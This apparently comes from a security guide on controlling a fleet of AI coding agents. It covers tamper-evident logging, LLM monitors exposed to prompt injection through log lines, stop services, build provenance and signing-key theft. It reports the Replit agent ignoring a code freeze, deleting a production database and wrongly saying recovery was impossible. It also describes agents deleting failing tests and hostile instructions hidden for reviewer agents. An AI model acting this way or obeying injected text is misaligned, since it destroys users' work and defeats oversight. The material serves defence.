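These outside records cover only what crosses the boundary. A command that reads a file inside agent 047's container reaches neither the gateway nor the repository server, although tools that monitor the machine's operating system can record it. Comparing records also helps little against prompt injection. A misled agent's runtime usually reports its actions accurately, so the records match, and investigators have to recognise the harm from the actions themselves.

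### How a tamper-evident log works

Moving the log to a separate store means that the company has to trust whoever controls the store. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes that even the store's operator makes. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that have the same fingerprint. The log works in four steps:

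1. When a record arrives, the store attaches the hash of the previous entry to it.
2. The store computes a new hash from the record and the attached hash.
3. At regular intervals, the store sends its latest hash to an auditor, who keeps it in an account that the store's operator cannot change.
4. The auditor later recomputes the hashes from the stored records and compares the result with the saved hash.

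In this example, the log holds three write requests from agent 047, for repositories 12, 31 and 14. Repository 31 belongs to another team, so an attacker wants to hide that request. To keep the arithmetic simple, each request's hash is the last two digits of (7 × the previous hash + the repository number). For the first request, the previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Original repository | Original hash | Altered repository | Recomputed hash |
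|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 31 | 15 | 12 | 96 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 86 |

The auditor saved 19, but the altered log gives 86. Deleting the second entry would give 98, and deleting the third would give 15. This toy function is easy to defeat, since changing the last repository to 47 makes the altered log give 19 again. Finding such a substitute is not feasible with a real function such as SHA-256.

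The method detects changes but doesn't prevent them. An attacker with control of the store can still delete the entire log. Schneier and Kelsey noted that preventing deletion requires write-once hardware. The attacker can also rewrite entries made since the auditor last saved a hash. If the auditor saves one every minute and each of the 200 agents submits five records a minute, the attacker can rewrite up to 1,000 records.

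Schneier and Kelsey's design protects records that must stay for a time on the machine that wrote them. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted server, and uses its current key to compute an authentication code for each entry. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine after the third entry finds only the fourth key. They cannot work backwards to the earlier keys, so they cannot forge the earlier entries.

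The design also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the entry's type. The trusted server can give a reviewer the keys for some types, and the reviewer can then read those entries but not change them undetected. Schneier and Kelsey considered the design useful only where the machine lacks a reliable connection for sending each entry away at once. Repair agents in a data centre normally have such a connection, so they would need the design mainly during network failures.

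In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the log server itself might be untrustworthy. For example, the server could show one version of the log to the repair team and another to investigators, each with a valid chain of hashes. Auditors can detect this if they share the hashes they have received and require the server to prove that the hashes all belong to one history.

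Crosby and Wallach estimated that, with a simple chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Their design hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the pairs of results, and so on up to a single hash at the top. A tree with 27 levels of pairs can hold 80 million events, and a proof needs only the hashes beside one path through it. Their proofs took 3 KB. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, enough for each of the 200 repair agents to submit more than eight records a second.

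Crosby and Wallach stressed that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. Whoever controls the server can change an event without being detected if they know that nobody will check it.

### A separate account for logs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends keeping logs and the tools that analyse them in separate accounts. In AWS's *Security OU*, part of its reference design for security, a Log Archive account stores security records from across the organisation. Reading them can require two permissions, one to open the file and another to use its decryption key. *SEC04-BP02 Capture logs, findings, and metrics in standardized locations* places the analysis tools in a Security Tooling account with read access to the archive.

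The repair company would therefore need at least three accounts, one each for the agents, the logs and the analysis program. An attacker who took over the agents' account could submit false records but not edit old ones, and an attacker who took over the analysis program could read the records but not change them.

AWS also uses hash chains in CloudTrail, its service for recording actions in customers' accounts. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes each log file and every hour produces a signed digest listing the hashes. AWS holds the private signing key, so a customer's administrator cannot forge a digest.

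According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest includes the hash and signature of the previous one. CloudTrail issues a digest even for an hour with no activity, so an auditor can tell a quiet hour from a missing file. But a gap does not prove tampering, because faulty settings or a service disruption can also delay digests.

An administrator with the right permission can still switch the recording off. This breaks the chain, and the first digest after a restart has empty fields for its predecessor's details. Turning the feature on produces digests but does not check them, so someone has to look for such breaks. AWS advises customers to limit the standard policy that allows full control of CloudTrail to as few people as possible.

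An optional lock on stored files prevents tampering instead of just detecting it. According to AWS, in the lock's strictest setting, "compliance mode", no user, not even the account's root user, can overwrite or delete a locked file during its retention period. For the repair company, this would protect old records even from a compromised administrator.

### Secrets in the logs

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory use and the model's internal reasoning as well as its outputs. A log of all this contains much of what the agents have read. In the repair fleet, the analysis program might see code from all 50 repositories, although no agent needs more than five.

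The log may also contain working credentials, just as Cloudflare found its customers' tokens in support cases. NIST's catalogue includes an option to analyse the full text of privileged commands, including the values passed to them, on a separate system. Those values can reveal an attack, but they can also include passwords people have typed.

The company can often log a hash of a secret instead of the secret itself. With a hash of an access token, investigators can find every use of a stolen token without being able to use it themselves. This works for long random tokens but not for short passwords, because an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. For a file edit, the log can hold the path and a hash of the new contents, while the contents stay in the repository under its own access rules.

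The collector should filter out secrets even if the runtimes already do, because a compromised runtime can skip the filtering. It should filter them before the store computes any hashes, since removing text later would break the hash chain.

Filters miss some secrets, and a locked store then preserves them. If agent 047 submits a database password that the collector fails to recognise, nobody can delete it from a store in compliance mode until the retention period ends, so the company has to replace the password. Where no such lock applies, a server using Crosby and Wallach's tree can delete agreed kinds of events and prove that it removed nothing else.

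### When the monitor uses a language model

A control added to the Australian manual in June 2026 calls for suitable AI models to help detect security events. Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts when attackers entered its systems in July. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, the company detected the breach by correlating the signals this process picked out. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline and identify the affected credentials.

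Commercial models blocked some of the requests in that analysis because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the exposed credentials inside the company. A company that plans to use an outside model should find out before an incident whether the model will process such logs.

Using a model also exposes the monitor to prompt injection. Narasimha points out that a single log line can redirect an agent that reads it. Each repair agent can submit records, so the reach graph gains an arrow from every runtime to the monitor. Agent 047's reach then includes the monitor's access to all ten teams' logs and its power to stop any agent.

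The monitor has to handle untrusted input and sensitive data, two of the three elements of the dangerous combination described earlier. The company therefore has to remove the third, a way to send information out. The analysis program should have no internet access and no tool for opening links or sending email.

Even a monitoring service's alerts can leak data. Hostile text might make the service's model write an alert with a web address that contains a password, and a chat program could send the password to the attacker by loading a preview of the page. Alerts are safer if they contain only fixed fields, such as the agent's name, a category and the relevant record numbers. An engineer can then open the original records.

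The analysis program also does not need to write to repositories, issue credentials, grant permissions or change its own prompt and detection rules. Any of these rights would let a malicious log line do more than distort an alert. The store should record what the program reads, because it is a valuable target. The 2024 logging guidance lists monitoring tools with privileged access among the highly privileged systems whose logs deserve priority.

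Removing these rights does not stop an attacker from trying to persuade the model that an attack is harmless, so fixed rules should run alongside the model. These rules can raise an alarm when an agent tries to write outside its team's repositories, when its reports do not match the gateway's, or when someone uses a decoy credential. The model can add alarms and rank them, but it should not be able to cancel an alarm from a fixed rule.

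### The right to stop an agent

A stop has to work from outside the agent's runtime, because a compromised agent can ignore a message telling it to stop. The gateway can refuse the agent's calls immediately. The issuer can refuse to renew the agent's token, which ends any direct access within 15 minutes. The platform can also freeze the process and keep its memory for investigators.

Platform permissions that allow a service to stop an agent often allow much more. In Kubernetes, anyone who can edit a deployment to scale it to zero can also replace the program it runs. Permission to use only the scale endpoint is narrower, but it still lets the holder add copies as well as remove them. If 20 agents share a deployment, lowering the number of copies by one may stop the wrong agent, because Kubernetes chooses which copy to remove. If the service deletes agent 047's pod directly, Kubernetes starts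 a replacement.

The company can avoid giving the monitor any of these permissions by putting a small stop service between the monitor and the platform. The service takes an agent's name and a record number as the reason, and can only suspend that agent. It uses no language model and reads no logs. The service may need a broad platform permission, but the monitor's credential works only for the suspend operation. Resuming an agent requires a different credential, which an on-call engineer holds. An attacker who takes over the monitor can suspend agents, but cannot resume them or install software.

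Mistaken stops may still be common. The repair fleet completes 2,400 tasks a day. Suppose hostile text misleads the agent in two of them, and the monitor catches 90% of misled agents but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal tasks. Each day it then stops about 1.8 misled agents and 24 agents working normally, so only 7% of its stops are correct. If an engineer needs half an hour to review each false alarm, the reviews take 12 hours a day.

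Stops that are easy to reverse are preferable. A repair agent's unfinished code change can wait, but suspending an agent halfway through a database update might leave the data unusable. For that kind of work, the gateway can let the current operation finish and refuse the next one.

Attackers can also exploit the monitor's power to stop agents. Someone exploiting a flaw in repository 12 might plant log entries that make the monitor suspend every agent trying to fix the flaw. The company can limit the harm by letting the monitor suspend at most ten agents an hour without human approval. But if one hostile text misled all 200 agents at once, the monitor would need most of a day to stop them under that limit. The on-call engineer therefore needs a separate way to stop the whole fleet at once. It should not require a second person's approval, because waiting would prolong the attack.

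The Five Eyes agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the repair fleet, the gateway could block agent 047's writes but let it continue to read code and run tests. If the alarm is false, this disrupts the agent's work less than stopping it completely, but a compromised agent could still copy the code it can read.

A similar choice arises when the log store fails. An attacker who takes the store offline can hide their actions if the agents keep working, or halt every repair if the agents all stop. NIST suggests partial shutdown or reduced operation where a complete shutdown would be too disruptive. It also suggests using a backup logging system during the failure. The repair agents could keep reading and testing code, and resume writing once the backup is receiving their records.

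## Who may change the software that agents run

The stop service can suspend agent 047, but the copy that replaces it will run whatever software the deployment service installs. An attacker who can change that software does not need to mislead an agent.

**Deployment authority** is the power to change what a runtime will run next: its code, container image, prompt, model version, tool list or settings. Suppose Priya, a release engineer, can replace the image that Team 3's agents run, but no rule gives her access to repositories 11 to 15. She can install an image that rewrites the code in all five. The platform gives the new image the same credentials as the old one, so the repository server accepts its requests. Her reach therefore includes that of every agent whose software she can change:

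reach(Priya) ⊇ reach(A), for each such agent A

It also includes permissions that the agents do not have yet. If an administrator gives Team 3 access to a customer database next month, an image that Priya installs today will be able to use that access.

A small change can be enough to control the agents. Someone who can edit only the model's address can direct the agents to their own server and choose every tool call. Editing the prompt gives less reliable control, because the model may not follow an instruction, but it adds the same arrow to the reach graph. Container images often have a movable label such as "stable", and anyone who can attach that label to another image can choose which software starts next.

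Outside suppliers can have deployment authority too. An agent's model reads the description of each tool, so the supplier of a tool server can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting a description after the company has approved it. Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of each tool's description at approval and quarantines the server if the hash changes.

### One change from proposal to installation

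Suppose Team 10's agents maintain repository 50, which contains the repair program, including its prompt and settings. Agent 191 writes a fix after finding that the program misreads some test results.

| Step | Identity | What it may do | What it must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Agent 191's task identity | Put the fix on a separate branch and request a merge | Approve the request or write to the main branch |
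| Review | Two engineers' own accounts | Approve one exact revision | Change the revision after approval |
| Build | A new identity for each build | Read the source and produce an image | Write to repositories, read the signing key or contact live systems |
| Signing | The build platform's signing service | Sign a record of what the platform built | Run code from the repository |
| Release approval | A release manager's account | Approve one image by its hash | Build or replace an image |
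| Installation | The installer | Put signed and approved images into runtimes | Build, sign or approve an image |

The requirement for two reviewers comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to installation. The current version, 1.2, added requirements for source code (SLSA, 2025). The highest level of its *Source* track requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, and defines a trusted person as a human. Agent 191's fix therefore needs two human reviewers, because an agent can't count as one of the two, as an engineer who writes a change can. Both reviewers must approve the final revision, since otherwise the agent could add a line after their review.

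The build needs tight limits because it runs repository scripts that an agent may have written. At its highest build level, SLSA requires a fresh environment for each build. It also prohibits builds from reading the platform's signing key, interfering with one another or planting false entries in a shared cache.

The release manager should approve an image by its hash rather than its name, because someone could later attach a name such as "version 12" to a different image. Narasimha's design likewise ties each human approval to a hash of the exact tool call, and the approval expires after a set time. For most changes to a live cluster, he recommends that agents only propose new settings. A person merges the proposal and separate software applies it, which leaves a history and makes the change easier to reverse.

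### Cloud access without a stored key

The installer needs access to the company's cloud account. If the pipeline keeps a permanent cloud key in its settings, a malicious build step may be able to copy it. A pipeline with a **federated identity** has no such key. It proves which job it is running and receives temporary access:

1. When a job starts, the pipeline platform gives it a signed token that names the repository, the branch and the environment, a label for the target such as "test" or "production".
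2. The job sends the token to the cloud provider's token service.
3. The token service verifies the token, then compares its fields with a rule that the company has written.
4. If they match, the service returns a cloud credential that lasts, for example, 15 minutes and has only the installer's permissions.

A valid signature is not enough, because a public pipeline platform signs tokens for all its customers. The rule has to check at least three more fields:

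| Field | Required value | Risk if the rule omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Repository 50 | A job from another repository, even another company's, gets the credential |
| Branch | Main | Agent 191 puts an altered pipeline file on its own branch and runs it there |
| Environment | Production | A test job on the main branch gets access to live systems |

The rule should require exact values, since a pattern such as "repair*" would also match a repository called "repair-experiments". On GitHub, when a job names an environment, the token's subject field by default contains the environment instead of the branch. A company that checks only the subject must therefore also configure GitHub to let only the main branch use the production environment.

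Narasimha gives the platform team control of the link between a workload and its cloud permissions, so that an agent cannot widen its own access by editing settings in its part of the cluster.

Pipelines can sign software in a similar way. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a pipeline that signs an agent card, a file that describes an agent to other programs. A certificate authority called Fulcio verifies the pipeline's token and issues a certificate that is valid for minutes. The pipeline signs the card, records the signature in a public append-only log and discards the private key. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but a malicious build script might also request a certificate if it runs in the same job. Signing should therefore run in a separate job that the script cannot influence.

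### What build provenance proves

**Build provenance** is a record of how a platform produced a file. It identifies the file by its hash and names the build platform and the inputs, such as the source repository. At SLSA's build level 1, the record only has to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to produce a record that others can authenticate, normally by its signature. Level 3 requires strong protections to prevent the build's own steps from forging the record.

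The record has no effect unless someone checks it. Before installing an image, the installer should:

1. verify the signature against a list of build platforms that the company trusts;
2. compute the image's hash and compare it with the hash in the record;
3. compare the source repository, the type of build and the other inputs with the expected values, and refuse the image if the record contains an input it does not recognise.

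The Janssen Project, which develops open-source identity software, publishes commands that check a downloaded file against both the expected repository and the expected version.

SLSA's specification warns that access rules letting only the official pipeline publish an image, which could in theory replace these checks, are almost impossible to get right and keep right. With the checks, an attacker who steals a password for the image store can upload an image, but the installer will refuse it. An attacker who can edit the installer's expected values can still get an image accepted, so changes to those values also need two people's approval.

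Provenance does not show that a change is safe. In SLSA's verification model, an attacker can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository. But Agent 191 can propose code for that repository. If a bug report misleads the agent into adding a back door and both reviewers miss it, the platform will build exactly what they approved and every check will pass. An insider who controls the build platform could also produce convincing false records. SLSA rates a package separately from its dependencies, so a well-documented image may contain a component of unknown origin.

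The image's provenance doesn't cover a prompt that an agent's runtime downloads at start-up, or a model that it calls on another company's servers. The company running the agents can put the prompt inside the image, but it still depends on the provider for an outside model.

### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025 an attacker altered a shared build component to expose credentials from other organisations' pipelines. The component, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a code change affects, and more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used it. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, traces the campaign back to November 2024.

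The attacker first exploited a pipeline at SpotBugs, an open-source tool for finding faults in code, and eventually gained write access to another open-source project, reviewdog. A pipeline at tj-actions ran a reviewdog component. The attacker altered that component and so obtained the token of a tj-actions bot account, which could write to changed-files.

They then made a malicious change under the name of Renovate, a bot that updates software, and added it to a genuine merge request from that bot. The repository merged the bot's requests automatically. The attacker then moved the component's existing version labels to the malicious revision, so pipelines set to use an old version received the malicious code, which printed secrets from the build machine's memory into the job's log. GitHub's audit log did not record label changes for organisations on the free plan, which made the attack harder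 to trace.

The US cyber security agency CISA reported in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) that the exposed secrets included access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, tokens for the npm package registry and private RSA keys.

Of 5,416 repositories that referred to the component, 614 ran the affected job during the attack and 218 leaked secrets, according to figures from the security company Endor Labs in Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. SecurityWeek reports that most of those secrets were tokens that expire when the job ends. But SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* reports that credentials for Docker, npm and Amazon's cloud also leaked, and these are not as short-lived.

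Checking that the component came from the right repository would not have helped, because the attacker had put the malicious code there. Naming an exact revision by its hash would have protected a pipeline from the moved labels, but GitGuardian found that only about 30% of the uses it examined specified a hash. The maintainers of tj-actions have since said they will stop using personal access tokens, according to SC Media.

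The first known target was AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for building AI agents that carry out blockchain transactions. Its pipeline ran the component with write access to the whole repository, and the attacker obtained a token with that access less than two hours before the wider attack. Unit 42 found that the attacker was unable to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. A malicious release of AgentKit could have given the attacker control of agents at every company that installed it.

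### An agent that can edit its own controls

The tj-actions repository let one bot skip review because its changes were routine. A company may want a similar exemption for its repair agents. SLSA's source rules allow an organisation to exempt a "trusted robot", defined as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. Agent 191 would not qualify if it could merge its own changes to repository 50, which contains its code. The definition also suits conventional automation better than agents, since a bug report can change an agent's behaviour without changing its code.

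Three kinds of file need particular care:

- **The pipeline file.** A platform may run a branch's own version of this file before anyone has reviewed it. Jobs on unreviewed branches should therefore have no secrets and no write access.
- **The tests.** An agent that has to make the tests pass can delete a failing test or change the expected result. The pipeline should run the main branch's copy of the tests against the proposed code.
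- **The agent's instructions.** A misled agent can copy a hostile instruction into the shared prompt, and all 200 agents may follow it after the next installation.

With the earlier figures, where each of the 200 agents has a task identity and a 0.005 chance of being misled, the expected number of exposed repositories is 1.0. Suppose the four agents working on repository 50 can also install changes to the shared prompt without review, and every agent then follows the changed prompt. The chance that at least one of the four is misled, exposing all 50 repositories, is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. This raises the expected number of exposed repositories to about 1.9 and makes the complete loss of the fleet a realistic possibility.

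Human reviewers can ask whether a change makes sense for the business, and text designed to steer a model may look odd to them. But people approve requests out of habit, as the 93% approval rate for one coding agent suggests. Narasimha acknowledges that the defence against subtly harmful proposals is the quality of the review, which infrastructure cannot provide.

A second agent can review every line of every change within minutes, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose hostile text misleads ten repair agents, and each submits one harmful change. A reviewing agent that independently misses 10% of harmful changes would let one through on average. If the same text misleads the reviewing agent 90% of the time, that agent would let nine through.

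A second agent is not an independent approver if any of these is true:

- It shares a credential, a process or a machine with the agent that wrote the change.
- It uses the same model, and so probably has many of the same weaknesses.
- It reads the bug report or comments that may have misled the first agent.
- It takes instructions from files that the first agent can edit.
- One person can start, configure or direct both agents.

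The last condition has a precedent among human accounts. *Threats and mitigations*, from SLSA's retired version 0.1, describes an attacker who proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from their main one. The remedy is to match every account to a unique person. An employee who can start 20 agents has 20 secondary accounts, so the company should count all of them as that employee.

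An attacker can hide instructions for a reviewing agent in the code it has to read, even if the agent uses a different model and has a separate administrator. The reviewing agent should therefore be able to reject a change or request closer review, but its approval should not replace a person's. An earlier draft of SLSA's source requirements defined a trusted robot as one that could approve changes, but the final version counts only humans towards the two approvals.

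The repository server refuses to merge a change to a protected file until a named owner approves it, so people's limited attention goes to the changes that matter most. SLSA's *Source* includes a broader version among its example controls, in which every part of the code has identified experts who must approve changes to it.

The list of protected files is easy to get wrong. A protected pipeline file may call an unprotected script in another folder, and a protected test may import an unprotected helper. It is safer to list the folders that agents may change and protect everything else, including the list. For repository 50, the company could combine the methods by having a second agent check every change and two people review whatever it does not reject.

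### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a service for building software by conversing with AI, deleted a production database, which held an app's live data. The user, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's account, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code. After some database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands.

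The commands succeeded because the agent had direct access to the production database while developing the app. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and production. SaaStr had assumed they were separate.

The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it, Fortune (2025) reported. According to heise online, he later said that the deleted data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

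Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". In a post that The Stack reproduced, he said the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically, to prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation, then in beta, has developers work on a dedicated development database by default.

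**Separation of development from production** means that agents write and test software with data and credentials separate from the live ones, and that changes go live only through the deployment service. With this separation, the agent's commands would have failed even though it ignored the code freeze.

The protection lasts only while the credentials stay separate. According to Replit's current documentation, an app may use a different database if the user has added its connection details by hand. In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying", and someone suggests in reply connecting the live app to the development database. Doing so would give the agent access to live data again.

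Some changes also have to move from development to production. Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, describes a fixed program that does this for changes to a database's structure. Such a program is more predictable than an agent, but if an agent's change removes a column, the program may remove it from the production database too. The files that specify these changes therefore belong among the protected files.

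### Whether approvals slow a fleet too much

Agents can write changes much faster than people can review them. If each of the repair fleet's 2,400 daily tasks produces one change and two people spend five minutes each reviewing it, the reviews take 400 hours a day, the full working time of 50 people. SLSA's specification suggests that a large company can require two-person review of every production change across thousands of employees, but there the number of possible reviewers grows with the number of authors. Adding agents increases the number of changes without adding reviewers.

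The company can reduce the work by basing the approval each change needs on the permissions of the program that will run it. Repository 50 controls all 200 agents, so every change to it needs two people. If tasks are spread evenly, it receives 48 changes a day, and two five-minute reviews of each take eight hours. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the total is 32 hours, a full day's work for four people. One daily release can install all the approved changes.

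Code in repository 12 runs with the payment service's permissions, so it deserves similar care. Automated tests and a second agent may be enough to check changes to a repository that holds only documentation.

Agents can also keep working while their changes await approval. Narasimha's design lets them read data and propose changes without approval, even in production. It requires approval for direct changes to production systems and forbids deletions there. He lists delay and approval fatigue as remaining drawbacks but reports no measurements of either. While one agent's change is waiting, another agent may edit the same file, and someone then has to reconcile the versions.

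In an emergency, the installer can restore the previous approved image without a new review. It should restore only recent versions, since an attacker might otherwise reinstall an old image with a known flaw. A new fix still needs review, but the on-call engineer can suspend the affected agents while the reviewers read it.

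## Who may create identities, grant permissions and hold signing keys

**Administrative authority** is the power to change who may do what. It includes the administrative service's own jobs and editing the rules that restrict others. For example, two people have to approve every change to repository 50, but whoever administers the repository server can turn that requirement off. Being able to grant a permission counts as having it, so an administrator's permissions include everything they could grant to themselves or to an account they control.

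### Direct and hidden administrators

A direct administrator holds a role with an obvious name, such as "owner" or "cluster-admin", while a hidden administrator has an ordinary job title and a permission that gives them the same power. For example, suppose Sam maintains the company's test machines and may attach any role in the cloud account to them. If he attaches the identity provider's role to one and logs in, the programs he runs there can grant permissions to anyone.

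Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this permission PassRole. Its *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* advises companies to name the roles that each person may pass, because a wildcard could let that person pass any role in the account. The activity log has no entry for passing a role, because it is not a separate operation. An investigator has to find the entry for the machine's creation or latest change and check which role it lists.

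According to Google Cloud's guidance, a service account is both an identity with permissions and a resource that other people can control. A company therefore has to limit what the account may do and who may use it. By default, every process on a virtual machine can get tokens for the account attached to that machine, so an agent with a shell tool there has all the account's permissions.

The table lists permissions to look for when reviewing an agent's access. It draws on the same guidance and on Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*.

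| Permission | What its holder can gain | Safer arrangement for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read or list stored secrets | Other programs' passwords and tokens | A tool server holds the one secret the task needs |
| Create workloads in Kubernetes | The access of any service account in the same namespace | The agent proposes the change and the installer makes it |
| Create tokens or keys for other accounts | Those accounts' identities | A fixed program issues task tokens |
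| "Bind", "escalate" or "impersonate" in Kubernetes | Roles or identities beyond the holder's own | Omit them, or list the few users the agent may act for |
| Approve certificate requests, when combined with the right to create them | Certificates in any name, including those of system components | Only the administrative service approves them |
| Change admission webhooks, which inspect objects entering the cluster | The power to read those objects and sometimes alter them | Only the administrative service changes them |
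| Attach an account to a machine, function or build | That account's permissions | The installer attaches one fixed account |
| Edit access policies, groups or custom roles | Whatever the policy can grant | The agent requests a change and people review it |

Permission names can be misleading. In Kubernetes, permission to "list" secrets lets the holder read their contents as well as their names. Permission to "get" the nodes/proxy resource sounds read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod on a machine, and those commands bypass the audit log.

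Narasimha denies agents access to secrets, service account tokens, access rules and the command that opens a shell in another container. He also denies them cluster-wide write permissions. The agents need none of these to repair code, so the fleet loses little without them.

A component still has to issue tokens for the agents. Google Cloud suggests splitting an application so that one part, a token broker, is allowed to request short-lived tokens for several narrow accounts and pass them to the other parts. The broker is an administrator because it can obtain any of those identities. In the repair fleet, it should be a small program that takes instructions from the task scheduler and uses no language model.

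### What a signing key can do

The holder of a signing key needs no administrator's account. With the key, an attacker can write a token for agent 191, the installer or a release manager, and the repository server cannot tell it from a genuine one. If N is the set of identities that the issuer can name, then:

reach(signing key) ⊇ ⋃ P(B), over all B in N

An attacker who has an issuer's signing key can forge tokens for any identity it issues, so those identities are no longer separate. If the repair company has one issuer, the attacker can access all 50 repositories, the pipeline and the logs. They can also bypass two-person approval by signing in as both people. Tying tokens to keys does not prevent this, because the attacker can put their own public key in the forged token.

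The issuer has no record of forged tokens because it never handled them. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with.

### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, an espionage group that investigators link to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

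Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It changed the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to that process. No alarm alerted its staff that an old key was still active.

Microsoft had separate issuers for consumers and organisations, so the key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But the company published both sets of public keys at one address, and the software libraries that checked tokens did not properly distinguish between them. The email service for organisations therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

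The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June through "Big Yellow Taxi", an alert its security team had written. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then pursued 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It later found that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

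Rejecting consumer keys in the organisations' email service would have protected the State Department, but not the victims' personal accounts. Retiring the key on time would have made it useless in 2023, but the group could perhaps have stolen a newer key by the same unknown route.

### Protecting the key and limiting what it covers

A **hardware security module** keeps an issuer's signing key inside the device, as a security chip does with an agent's key. An attacker who takes over the signing service can submit tokens for signature but cannot copy the key. The company can also count the signatures the module makes and compare the total with the issuer's records.

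In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its token signing keys to such hardware, with automatic rotation. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which protect a program's memory from the software hosting it. According to Microsoft, about 95% of the signing machines for organisations' accounts had also moved by November 2025. The company says these changes address the methods it suspects the group used, but nobody can confirm that they block the method it actually used, because the cause is unknown.

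**Separate issuers** limit which identities an intruder can forge with a stolen key. The repair company could have one issuer for agents, one for services and one for staff. An intruder with the agents' key could then reach all 50 repositories but could not forge a release manager's approval. If each team had its own issuer, a stolen key would expose only five repositories. This works only if every service checks which names each issuer is allowed to issue, the check that failed at Microsoft. The keys also need separate administrators and machines, or one intruder may collect them all. The drawback is that there are more keys to replace and every service has a longer list of trusted issuers.

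**Rotation** replaces a key regularly, so that a stolen copy stops working. The Board gives monthly replacement as an example. For the repair fleet, it would take five steps:

1. The issuer creates a new key pair and publishes the new public key beside the old one.
2. It waits until every service has fetched the new public key.
3. It starts signing with the new private key.
4. It waits 15 minutes for the last token signed with the old key to expire.
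5. It withdraws the old public key and destroys the old private key.

If the issuer skips the second step, services refuse genuine tokens and the agents stop. If it skips the fifth, anyone who stole the old key can keep using it. Automation makes both mistakes less likely, but not every identity server offers it. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared NIST's draft guidance with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and found a request for automatic key rotation in Keycloak's backlog.

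An issuer can also record every token it creates and have services look up each token they receive. A forged token with a valid signature then fails because it has no record. Google rebuilt its identity system to rely on such records as far as possible. Every request then depends on this lookup, and the Board notes that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

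The Board also wants providers to log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. For the repair company, this means keeping the issuer's logs longer than the 18 months it keeps agents' records.

### Ceilings that an administrator cannot exceed

A company may want team leads to manage their own agents' access. A **permission ceiling** is the most access an identity can have, whatever anyone grants it. If a team lead grants an agent access to repositories 12 and 31, but the ceiling covers only repositories 11 to 15, the agent can access only repository 12.

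AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example in which an administrator lets a colleague, Zhang, create user accounts:

1. The administrator writes a ceiling for new users that excludes the log store, one production server and the management of other users.
2. She allows Zhang to create users only if he attaches this ceiling to them.
3. She forbids him to edit the ceiling or remove it from anyone, and puts a ceiling on his own account too.

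When Zhang, an administrator, forgets to attach the permission limit to a new user, the system refuses to create the account. This protects against a careless or compromised administrator granting too much access.

The example also shows how hard it is to write a ceiling without gaps. Zhang can create a user who can read stored files that Zhang himself cannot, so the administrator is in effect trusting him with those files. The ceiling leaves out the service that stores secrets but does not expressly forbid access to it, so a rule attached to a secret can still let a new user read that secret. Zhang may also reset passwords and create access keys for every user except the administrator. If the company appoints a second administrator and forgets to add that account to the exception, Zhang can log in as that person and act without the limits of his ceiling.

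Permission ceilings add work because someone with higher authority has to raise them when a team's tasks change, and an engineer investigating a refused request has to check both the grant and the ceiling.

### Temporary rights and a second approver

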